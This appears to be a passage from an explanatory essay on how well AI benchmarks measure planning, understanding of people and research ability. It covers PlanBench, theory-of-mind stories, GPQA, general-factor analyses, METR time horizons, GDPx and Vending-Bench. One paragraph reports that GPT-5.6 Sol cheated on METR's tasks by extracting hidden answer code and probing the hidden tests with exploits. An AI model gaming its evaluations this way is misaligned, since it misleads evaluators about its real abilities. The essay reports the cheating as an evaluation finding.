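The errors fit what the benchmark is meant to test. In the 140 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5 that the researchers reviewed, the most common problem was fitting the parts of a plan together. The model might miss the cheapest combination of products and coupons, or schedule two activities at once. It also made simpler mistakes, such as booking flights for four people when only two tickets were left. Scores fell steadily as trips grew from two days to seven.

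To pass these tasks, a model has to gather facts, compare options and keep a budget in mind while settling details, as anyone planning a real trip does. Block puzzles that can be solved by a fixed routine do not test this. But the makers started each task from a solution and adjusted the database until exactly one best answer existed. A real trip may have no single best plan, and travellers sometimes have to decide which of their wishes to give up.

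### A plan written in one sitting

GPT-5.2 used its search tools about 224 times per travel task, so a model can work for a long time before it submits an itinerary. The task ends there, so the model never has to adjust the plan because a train is late or the traveller dislikes the hotel. Everything that could go wrong is already in the database, where the model can find it before committing to anything.

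Long-term planning also involves finding out much later that an earlier decision was a mistake, as the couple with the café did. A test that ends when the model submits its plan, even a ten-year plan, doesn't measure whether the model can notice such a mistake, find its cause and change course.

PlanBench includes a task on revising plans, in which a block the hand was holding unexpectedly ends up on top of another block. The prompt states exactly what has changed and asks for a new plan, and GPT-4 succeeded 48.1% of the time. The model doesn't have to notice the change or work out what happened, so it is solving another fully described puzzle.

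Revising a plan is partly a matter of planning again, so being able to solve each new puzzle should help a model cope with a changing world. A system that could not produce a workable plan from a full description would struggle even more with a partial one. But a café owner also has to judge which facts are worth finding out, how long to wait before giving up on an idea, and how much money to hold back in case it fails. The higher scores remove one reason for thinking that language models could not plan over long periods. Evidence that they can has to come from tests in which their earlier choices affect the situations they face later, as in simulated businesses.

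### Stories about false beliefs

In the 1980s, psychologists began using short stories to find out when children understand that another person can believe something untrue. Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford University, wrote new ones for language models. In one, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it, reads the label. The model then completes one sentence about what the bag contains and another about what Sam believes it contains. To get both right, it has to distinguish the bag's actual contents from Sam's mistaken belief about them.

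Early in 2023 Kosinski reported that recent models passed many such tests, and suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in them unintentionally. Tomer Ullman, a cognitive scientist at Harvard University, soon replied with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). In one version of his test the bag was transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn. In another, Sam could not read. GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would expect chocolate.

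The disguised problems in PlanBench change nearly every word but keep the same solution. Ullman instead kept nearly every word but changed the situation so that the right answer was different. A model that relies on the familiar wording will tend to repeat the familiar answer, as GPT-3.5 did. Ullman also argued that a good average score should not outweigh such failures. If a calculator got 7 × 8 right but failed whenever the larger number came first, nobody would say that it could multiply half the time.

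Kosinski made his test stricter in the published version, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024). Each of the 40 tasks consists of eight versions of a story, including some in which the character's belief is true, and a model gets credit only if it answers all eight correctly. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about the level of six-year-olds in earlier studies, while GPT-3.5 solved 20%. This rebuts the suspicion that GPT-4 simply repeated whatever was on the label, but another small change to the stories might still have made it fail.

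A failure on the transparent bag story is also hard to interpret. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi and colleagues (2024) changed the story a little at a time to find where models went wrong. Often the models had failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent bag recognises what is in it. That is a real gap, but it has more to do with understanding what people see than with reasoning about their beliefs.

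*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared models with 1,907 people on several tests. GPT-4 matched or exceeded people on tests of false beliefs, hints and irony. It did badly on stories in which someone says something hurtful without knowing it, such as one in which a guest criticises curtains that the host has just bought. GPT-4 could explain why the remark would hurt, but would not say whether the guest had known about the curtains. When the researchers asked which was more likely, it answered correctly, so its low score had come from caution.

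A model can also identify what a person believes but fail, unless prompted, to use that information when predicting what the person will do. *SimpleToM* (Gu et al., 2024) tests this with short stories. In one, Mary takes a can of crisps to a supermarket till, unable to see that the contents are mouldy. GPT-4o correctly identified whether the character was aware of the problem in 95.6% of such cases, but correctly predicted what the character would do next in only 49.5%, about the same as guessing between two options. For example, it could identify that Mary was unaware of the mould and still predict that she would report it. Reminding the model of its first answer and prompting it to reason about the character's beliefs raised the accuracy of its predictions to 93.5%.

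All these results date from before 2025 and don't describe today's models. Later results don't show steady improvement either. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) built versions of classic psychological experiments into a word-guessing game. The leading reasoning models of the time did worse on them than older models, so the training that helped so much with block puzzles did not automatically help here. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) traces part of the continuing disagreement to different standards. Some researchers want a model to give the answers people give, while others want it to arrive at them in a similar way.

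The dispute matters less for Finnveden's claim than it may seem to, because he wrote about understanding *particular* humans. Sam has no history, habits or friends, so the right answer is what almost anyone would believe after reading the label. Anna, the engineer who turned down a promotion, is interesting because she did not do what most engineers would. A model could answer every question about Sam correctly and still be unable to predict what Anna would do.

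Making Sam more detailed would not solve this. A writer could give her a difficult childhood and a fear of chocolate, but the writer would also decide how these affect her, so the model would only have to predict what the writer found plausible. A real person can act in ways that nobody expected, including herself. General skill at reasoning about beliefs probably helps with understanding an individual, just as a new doctor needs to know how bodies usually work before she can treat an unusual patient. Testing whether a model understands a particular individual requires real volunteers. Some of these tests use digital twins, which are models given data on one person and asked to answer as that person would.

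### Science exams

GPQA comes closest to looking like research. Rein and colleagues (2023) designed it to have questions that people could not simply look up. Skilled non-experts with web access spent more than half an hour on each four-option question and got only 34% right. The Diamond subset keeps the questions that experts could answer and most non-experts could not.

In one GPQA question, a scientist finds a protein that helps barley tolerate heat, but discovers that wheat doesn't produce its counterpart. The correct answer, out of four possible explanations, is that a chemical mark on the proteins the DNA winds around keeps the gene switched off. To choose it, a test-taker has to know how cells turn genes into proteins and see why the other three explanations wouldn't stop wheat from producing the protein. Working biologists need to be able to do both.

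Humanity's Last Exam tests more specialized knowledge. One question is how many pairs of tendons a small paired bone in the tail of hummingbirds supports. When the exam appeared in January 2025, leading models scored below 10%, partly because its makers had dropped questions that such models answered correctly. In February 2026 Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.4% without search or other tools, and 94.3% on GPQA Diamond. Google tests its own models, and later models from several companies have probably scored higher on both benchmarks.

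The answer keys also become doubtful at this level. In 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and estimated that published research contradicts about 29% of the answers. A model that knows the literature better than the question writer would then have correct answers marked wrong.

This is a mild form of a more basic difficulty, which is that a fixed answer key leaves out correct answers its writer did not know. Suppose someone taking the wheat question thinks of a fifth explanation that no biologist has considered, and it turns out to be true. They could not select it, because the question offers only four. If the question were open-ended, a grader using the key would still mark the answer wrong, because it differs from the one in the key.

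The wheat question also leaves out most of the scientist's work. Its writer has already decided that the missing protein is worth explaining, narrowed the possible causes to four and made sure that one is correct. The nurse who suspected that the lift was disturbing her patients had to find the pattern, a possible cause and a way of testing it herself.

An examiner could get somewhat closer to real research by asking about results that nobody has published yet. The model could not have read the answer, so a correct prediction would show that it can reason beyond its training data. But the examiner would still have chosen a question that can be answered with available methods. Much of the uncertainty in research comes from not knowing whether a question has an answer or whether available methods can reach it. Unsolved problems restore some of that uncertainty.

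## Correlations across many benchmarks

A school that has never taught physics can still guess fairly well which pupils will be good at it from their mathematics marks, because other schools have taught both subjects and found that the marks correlate. Scores on AI benchmarks also correlate. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation (where 1 means identical rankings) of 0.79 between tests in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between tests in different categories, such as mathematics and programming. Ilić and Gignac report in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024) that people's scores on different mental tests correlate at only about 0.45 to 0.50 on average. If the tested abilities are so closely linked in AI systems, high scores might also be evidence about the three abilities that the tests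 leave out.

### One scale from many benchmarks

An old model and a new one may have no test in common, but models released between them have usually taken some of the tests that each of them took. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use these overlaps to put all the models on one scale. They assume that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

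where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets a predicted score of 50%. If its capability is one unit higher, the prediction is 73% on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and 95% on one with a slope of 3.

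A computer program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predictions are as close as possible to the 1,324 real scores, which come from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty changes none of the predictions. Ho and colleagues therefore gave a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 to Winogrande, the pronoun puzzles that GPT-3 attempted. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high setting, has 2.65, so the formula predicts that they solve 83% and 93% of the puzzles. The curve is a simplification. For instance, it starts at zero, although a model that guesses gets about half of the puzzles right.

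Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates as new results come in. The index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, scores 150, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In September 2026, its page on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra listed the model's score as 167, the highest at the time.

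Equal differences in these points need not reflect equal differences in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 need not be the same improvement as going from 115 to 130, because the spacing of the scores depends on the curve that the statisticians chose.

The single number reproduces the scores quite well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues report an average R² of 0.81, meaning that the predictions account for about 81% of the variation, but those same scores had been used in the fit. A harder test was to predict time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. They fitted a line relating capability scores to time horizons for about 60% of the models with a known time horizon,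 then tested it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, compared with 0.75 for predictions from GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 0.62 across the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. This is some evidence that the scale also applies to a different kind of test, though time horizons and capability scores have both risen steadily over the years.

### How much one factor explains

Researchers can also ask how many separate dimensions the scores contain. Principal component analysis, a common method, looks for the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between models. It then looks for a second sum that captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on. If there are K tests and every pair correlates at r, the first component accounts for a share of

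(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

of the variation. Ten tests that correlate at 0.5 give 55%, which is about what psychologists find in people. If they correlate at 0.8, the share is 82%. When one component dominates like this and every test has a positive weight in it, researchers call it a general factor.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) report such a factor, as Ilić and Gignac had earlier. Kearns also found one before making the changes described below.

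| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable. Kearns's, for example, is a share of only the variation that the tests have in common. The choice of tests probably matters too. Krakauer used two mathematics tests, a programming test, a science exam and a general-knowledge exam. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses a broader collection that includes video, games and computer use, in which the first component captures only about half of the variation.

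The same analysis found a second component that was barely larger than random data would produce. Models that score high on it are good at working as agents but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Anthropic, which makes Claude, has concentrated on programming agents, so the component may reflect a company's priorities more than any natural division between abilities.

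The general factor may also be weakening. In Krakauer's data, it explained 92% of the variation on four tests among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. The later group contains four models, too few to establish a trend.

### Predicting a test that was left out

Kearns built his structured capabilities model to separate ability from model size. It includes several capabilities instead of one, and each can depend on the logarithm of the number of parameters. The capabilities determine the scores through an S-shaped curve, with some random error for each test. He fitted the model to 19 groups of multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, which range from detecting sarcasm to keeping track of objects that people swap.

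Removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between the 19 tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains part of the pattern but far from all of it. In the full model, three factors replaced the dominant one, explaining 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variation. Kearns takes this as a sign that size created the illusion of a general factor. But in his own comparison, a version with the S-shaped curve but without size produced almost the same three factors. This suggests that the change came from the curve instead, so the number of abilities the analysis finds depends partly on the curve it assumes.

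Kearns then left out one task at a time and estimated the capabilities from the other 18. He used the lowest 80% of scores on the omitted task to learn how scores depended on those capabilities, then predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an earlier method based on principal components and 3.56 for predictions from size alone. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). Across tasks, the errors ranged from 0.08 for questions about a table of penguins to 5.88 for questions about when someone could have been free during the day.

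Even this success required scores on the omitted task from most of the models, because Kearns could not otherwise have known how the task depended on the capabilities. The method would have no data to learn from for a test that no model had taken, such as one of running a café.

### Holding the release date constant

Epoch AI warns that differences in release date can produce correlations between benchmarks in its data, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. Similarly, phones from 2026 take better photographs and have more storage than phones from 2012. The two features correlate strongly across all the phones of those years, though extra storage doesn't improve the camera. Among phones released in the same month, the correlation may be weak.

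A partial correlation estimates how closely two scores go together among models with the same release date. If the scores correlate at r with each other, and at d₁ and d₂ with the date, it is

(r − d₁d₂) / √((1 − d₁²)(1 − d₂²))

If two scores correlate at 0.90 and each correlates at 0.94 with release date, the date alone would produce a correlation of 0.94 × 0.94, or about 0.884, between them. The partial correlation, which controls for date, is (0.90 − 0.884) / (1 − 0.884), or about 0.14. Knowing that a new model was unusually good at one test for its date would therefore tell us very little about how it did on the other.

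Small changes in these inputs change the partial correlation a lot. If each score correlated with the date at 0.85 instead of 0.94, the partial correlation would be 0.64. If the correlation with the date stayed at 0.94 but the scores correlated with each other at 0.95, it would be 0.57. A few dozen models are too few to measure such correlations precisely enough to be confident of the result.

Correlations between real scores seem to depend less on time than those in the first example. Krakauer fitted a straight-line trend over time to each of his five benchmarks. Release date explained 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, equivalent to correlations with the date of about 0.69 to 0.85. After he subtracted the trends, the scores still correlated at 0.71 on average, and the first component's share of the variance fell only from 90% to 77%. The sample was only 19 models, but the results suggest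 that the general factor reflects more than the passage of time.

Holding the date constant is a crude correction. It can remove too much, because a real improvement that made newer models better at everything would disappear along with the trend. It can also remove too little, because two models from the same month may have had very different training budgets, and a bigger budget tends to raise every score.

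Preparation for tests is another common cause of these correlations. *Training on the Test Task* (2024) found that newer models at first seemed to have no unfair advantage over older ones on two older benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. An advantage appeared when the researchers rewrote the questions in the multiple-choice style of MMLU, a popular general-knowledge exam. Newer models had apparently become better at that style of question, which would raise their scores on many exams, whatever the subject.

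### From the general factor to the three abilities

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each of them because customers want them all. Planning, understanding people and having new ideas would improve without targeted work in the deep world but not in the contingent one.

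There is a reasonable case for the deep world. The correlations remain after correction for date and size, and a scale built from ordinary benchmarks predicted time horizons better than most single benchmarks did. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use to study reasoning, working memory and mental flexibility. Across ten models, the combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, although nobody designed the tests with those benchmarks in mind. In people, the general factor also predicts success at work, which is very different from an exam. Long-term planning draws on knowledge and reasoning, which benchmarks test, so a model at 167 on the ECI is probably better at it than one at 125.

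However, these correlations are all between abilities that somebody has found a way to test. Finnveden's three abilities are mostly missing from the data because they are hard to test. This also makes them hard to train, since reinforcement learning requires a way to score what the model does. The abilities most likely to lag behind the general factor are therefore the least likely to be included in the data used to calculate it. For these three abilities, this seems to me the better argument, though it gives no reason to doubt that the factor can predict performance on another mathematics exam.

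Raven's matrices, one of the three psychological tests, show that the factor can fail to capture an ability. Each matrix is a grid of patterns with one piece missing. When the models solved them as pictures, their scores correlated at only 0.09 with the average of the standard benchmarks, but at 0.87 with another set of visual puzzles, ARC-AGI-2. The second figure is based on six models, and both could be far from the true values. Still, the general average would have given almost no indication of which models were good at these puzzles.

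Epoch AI suggests looking for more cases like this by building tests of unusual abilities and checking whether scores on them correlate with the general factor. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a candidate, EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models learn from experience. Models struggle with the game, but their scores could still correlate with the general factor if the models with the highest general scores are the least bad players.

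Suppose researchers had a trustworthy measure of planning for some models, and it correlated at 0.8 with the ECI among models of about the same age. They could then use the index to predict how well another model of that age plans, with a typical error 40% smaller than if they assumed the model was average. The index would be useful indirect evidence of planning, but only because researchers had the trustworthy measure to compare it with.

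A proxy for the missing measure doesn't help much, because two things that each correlate with the proxy may not correlate with each other. If a quiz on business decisions correlates at 0.7 with both the general factor and real planning, the correlation between the factor and real planning can still be anywhere from about zero to 1.

Planning has more candidates for such a measure than the other two abilities, but the general factor may fit them relatively badly. Twelve benchmarks, led by GPQA Diamond, make up 80% of the weight in Epoch AI's first component. The Agent Company, which simulates office work, and a test based on the factory-building game Factorio are not among them, but both have large weights in the second component. Gaps in the data may partly explain this, since Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores.

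None of the benchmarks in those lists tests knowledge of a real individual. To find out whether general capability helps models predict someone like Anna, researchers would have to ask models with different general scores to make predictions about the same volunteers, and see whether the stronger models do better. A correlation with new scientific ideas is even harder to measure, because it needs many models with a range of results, and most models have made no confirmed discovery.

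## Tasks graded by how long they take people

The time horizons that Ho and colleagues predicted from ordinary benchmark scores come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR wanted to explain why rapidly improving models still could not reliably do the job of a remote assistant. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests that the models had more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out any one of them. If so, it makes sense to measure the length of the tasks a model can finish.

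### From human times to a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current method. The method starts with a suite of about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which every repair exposes another fault. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems would not count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them and finish in an hour.

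METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks and records how long they take. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without a reliable human time, METR mostly uses experts' estimates. The model then attempts each task, usually six or eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

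METR then fits a curve to the model's results. The predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where σ is the same S-shaped function that Epoch AI uses for its capabilities index, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the expression inside σ is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon.

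Suppose a model's horizon is 120 minutes, and each doubling of a task's length subtracts 0.6 from the number inside σ (a β of about 0.87). A 15-minute task is three doublings shorter than the horizon, so the number is 1.8 and the predicted success rate is about 86%. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer, so the number is −1.2 and the predicted success rate is about 23%. The model's 80% time horizon is about 24 minutes, because a success rate of 80% requires the number to be 1.39, which happens 2.3 doublings below the 120-minute horizon. Someone who needs at least that success rate would have to keep tasks to about 24 minutes or less.

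### How precise the figures are

The margins of error on time horizons are very wide. In January 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR, a main author of the original paper, published a list of ways people misread time horizons. He gave the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

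By March 2026, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes. Such an estimate can depend heavily on a handful of tasks. In an analysis METR published that month, excluding the tasks whose text and solutions are public reduced the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from five machine-learning research tasks, mostly about making something run better, at which Opus 4.6 happened to be very good. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks.

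Better performance on short tasks can lower a model's 50% horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Its occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, and a flatter curve drops to 50% at a longer task length. The same change nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to just over two hours.

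The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how this uncertainty affects the results. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. So the trend is much more trustworthy than any one model's position on it, although ErnestScribbler could not test what happens if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people.

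Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not be equally difficult, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks hardly get harder for the models between about two and 30 minutes of human time. Getting from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

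### Running out of long tasks

METR enlarged its suite in January 2026 but acknowledged that the new version still had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do (METR, 2026). No task in it was longer than 30 hours. If a model passes nearly every task, the point where its curve crosses 50% depends on a few very long tasks or lies beyond the longest one. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The suite therefore cannot show which of two models above 16 hours is better, even if they differ a great deal.

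Cheating adds to the uncertainty in time horizons. In June, METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the suite and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness. The model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer in one task, and in another it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were. Counting such runs as passes raises the time horizon, counting them as failures lowers it, and leaving them out means there is even less data about the long tasks. METR concluded that the measurement depended heavily on this choice, so GPT-5.6 Sol has no single time horizon to compare with another model's.

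By September, METR was relying on much smaller sets of harder problems. To test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, METR (2026) used five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

A larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), followed on 20 November and presents METR's evidence on how far public models could speed up AI research. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly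 every 3.6 months. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither gives an uncertainty interval for Astra.

Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing an evaluation involves deciding what is worth finding out, as planning and research do. Newsroom America also notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success takes a long time to confirm, as it almost always does for a long-term plan.

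### Working time and waiting time

A week-long time horizon does not necessarily mean that a model can plan a week ahead, and Kwa lists several reasons why. A time horizon is the amount of human labour that a model can replace half the time. It does not measure how long the model works, and models are usually much faster than people on the tasks they solve. METR's tasks are also self-contained, and none includes repeated exchanges with a person, while most jobs that take people months involve working with others. Kwa writes that if a model had a three-year horizon, nobody could say whether that meant three years with a manager's usual feedback or three years alone.

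A more basic difference is between how long a task takes and how long it takes to find out whether it went well. The couple who opened a café could have compared leases and signed one in an afternoon, so by METR's measure choosing a lease is a task of a few hours, but they didn't learn until November whether they had chosen well. A programmer may need forty hours to repair a large program but can run it every few minutes to see whether the last change helped. Choosing the lease takes more foresight, even though the repair takes far longer. The "horizon length" that Finnveden borrowed from Cotra was closer to this waiting time, since it concerned how long it takes to tell whether something works. METR's time horizon does not measure it, despite the similar name.

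Still, METR's long tasks require learning from failed attempts, which the block puzzles and travel itineraries did not. A programmer who is debugging has to drop wrong theories and choose each next step based on what has already failed. A model that completes forty hours' worth of such work has revised its approach many times. This is direct evidence of planning when feedback is quick and easy to get, and much more than anyone could have inferred from GPT-3's scores.

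Results from programming tasks may not hold for other kinds of work. According to Kwa, time horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. He estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. METR has also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their success rates drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it.

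Even across different kinds of office work, a task's length does not reliably predict its difficulty. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* (2026) compares three workplace benchmarks. In February 2026, the best score was 4% on real freelance projects that take people 29 hours on average, and 74% on GDPval, whose tasks average seven hours. But it was 30% on a third benchmark, whose tasks average two hours. The experts who wrote the third benchmark tried to make it hard for models. Its tasks come with much more information than anyone needs, whereas GDPval's come with only what is necessary.

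Records from inside a company show a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without help.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rates at least roughly doubled in seven months, but a model with a time horizon of a working week should complete well over half of the tasks in both rows. Success rates also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

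In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam takes such figures as proof that METR's chart badly misleads people about what AI can do at work. He has a point about selection, since a benchmark that a computer can mark will favour clear-cut tasks. But part of the gap comes from how METR measures human time. The people it pays are new to each task, and METR says they probably take longer than someone who already knows the project would. An eight-hour task in METR's suite may therefore take an OpenAI engineer much less than a day. The chart does not represent office work in general, as METR itself says.

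### Small errors over many steps

Horizons could also grow without any improvement in planning. Suppose a task consists of many steps, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the whole thing. The chance of getting through *n* steps is pⁿ, which falls to one half at

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

A model that is 99% accurate on each step completes a 69-step task without error about half the time. A model that is 99.9% accurate does the same on a 693-step task. The second model can finish tasks ten times as long, although it would score less than one percentage point higher on a test of single steps and may be no better at choosing which steps to take.

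Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by separating execution from planning. They gave models a table that matched words to numbers. At each turn, the models received some of the words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The researchers supplied every step, so the models had nothing to plan. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn. A system can therefore become much better at long tasks purely by executing more reliably.

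The experiment also showed that the simple formula is wrong about how errors arise. Accuracy per turn fell during the run, partly because models made more mistakes when they could see their own earlier ones. Making the models larger did not fix this, but letting them reason before answering reduced it. When one error makes others more likely, a model gets through fewer steps before failing than its accuracy on the first step would suggest.

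Recovery has the opposite effect. If a model gets 1% of steps wrong but notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage. Half of its runs then complete 693 steps without lasting damage, the same as if it made a tenth as many mistakes and repaired none. For long tasks, the ability to notice mistakes may matter more than the original error rate.

METR's data suggest that random slips are not the main reason models fail. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's time horizon, GPT-5 passed every attempt at about a third of the tasks and failed every attempt at another third. If each attempt were like a coin toss, six attempts at a task would all succeed less than 2% of the time. The model fails repeatedly because of something about particular tasks. It could lack knowledge they require or keep using a plan that doesn't work, but we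 can't tell which from pass/fail results alone.

Some planning mistakes do not fit the formula. If the café is on the wrong street, the couple can carry out every later step perfectly and still go out of business.

### Finding the context

Most of METR's tasks clearly specify what the model has to do and what it has to work with. In GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, the model has to work out more of this itself. The benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law and software engineering. In a finance task that Under30CEO describes, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the relevant facts in some 2,000 files, as a junior employee would. Systems have up to eight hours per task, but this is not a time horizon, because it limits how long the machine can work rather than measuring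 how long the task takes a person.

*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models had beaten that score later that month, by 26 November: GPT-6.2 Astra with 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%.

The low scores partly reflect how SemiAnalysis chose the tasks. It wanted ones that leading models would usually fail, so the scores don't show that AI can do only a fifth of such work. Safety filters also stopped some models from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended). At launch GPT-6 Astra was in third place, but it came first without those three fields, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026). The same article describes the 14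 firms that supplied the tasks as sellers of training data to AI companies. Such firms have an interest in showing that models still have a lot to learn.

In finance and law, nearly every model scored zero at launch. By default, those tasks are marked all or nothing, so an analysis with one wrong figure scores the same as a blank page. The zeros show that the models could not deliver finished work, but not whether they failed to find the right files, misread them or made a mistake at the end.

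Passing such a task is better evidence of planning than passing a travel-itinerary task, because the model has to choose which files to open, identify what is missing and stop once it has enough information. But the eight hours end long before any consequences could appear in the snack company's next annual accounts. To include such consequences, a test has to simulate a year of events or put the system in charge of something real.

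## Simulated businesses and agents doing real work

In a simulated business, a model's early choices shape what it faces later, just as the lease shaped the café couple's first year.

### A year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, which studies businesses run by AI agents, built the simulation *Vending-Bench 2*. The model gets $500 and a vending machine, and tries to have as much money as possible after one simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates, orders stock, sets prices and answers complaints. Some suppliers cheat, deliveries can be late or fail, and customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to TechFeed.

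The table combines Andon Labs' leaderboard from late September 2026 with newer results from its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Each figure is an average of five or six runs.

| Model | Developer | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | $10,937 |
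| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |

Small differences in this table mean little. Opus 5's average is $245 higher than Opus 4.7's, but its margin of error on the leaderboard is about $2,100 either way.

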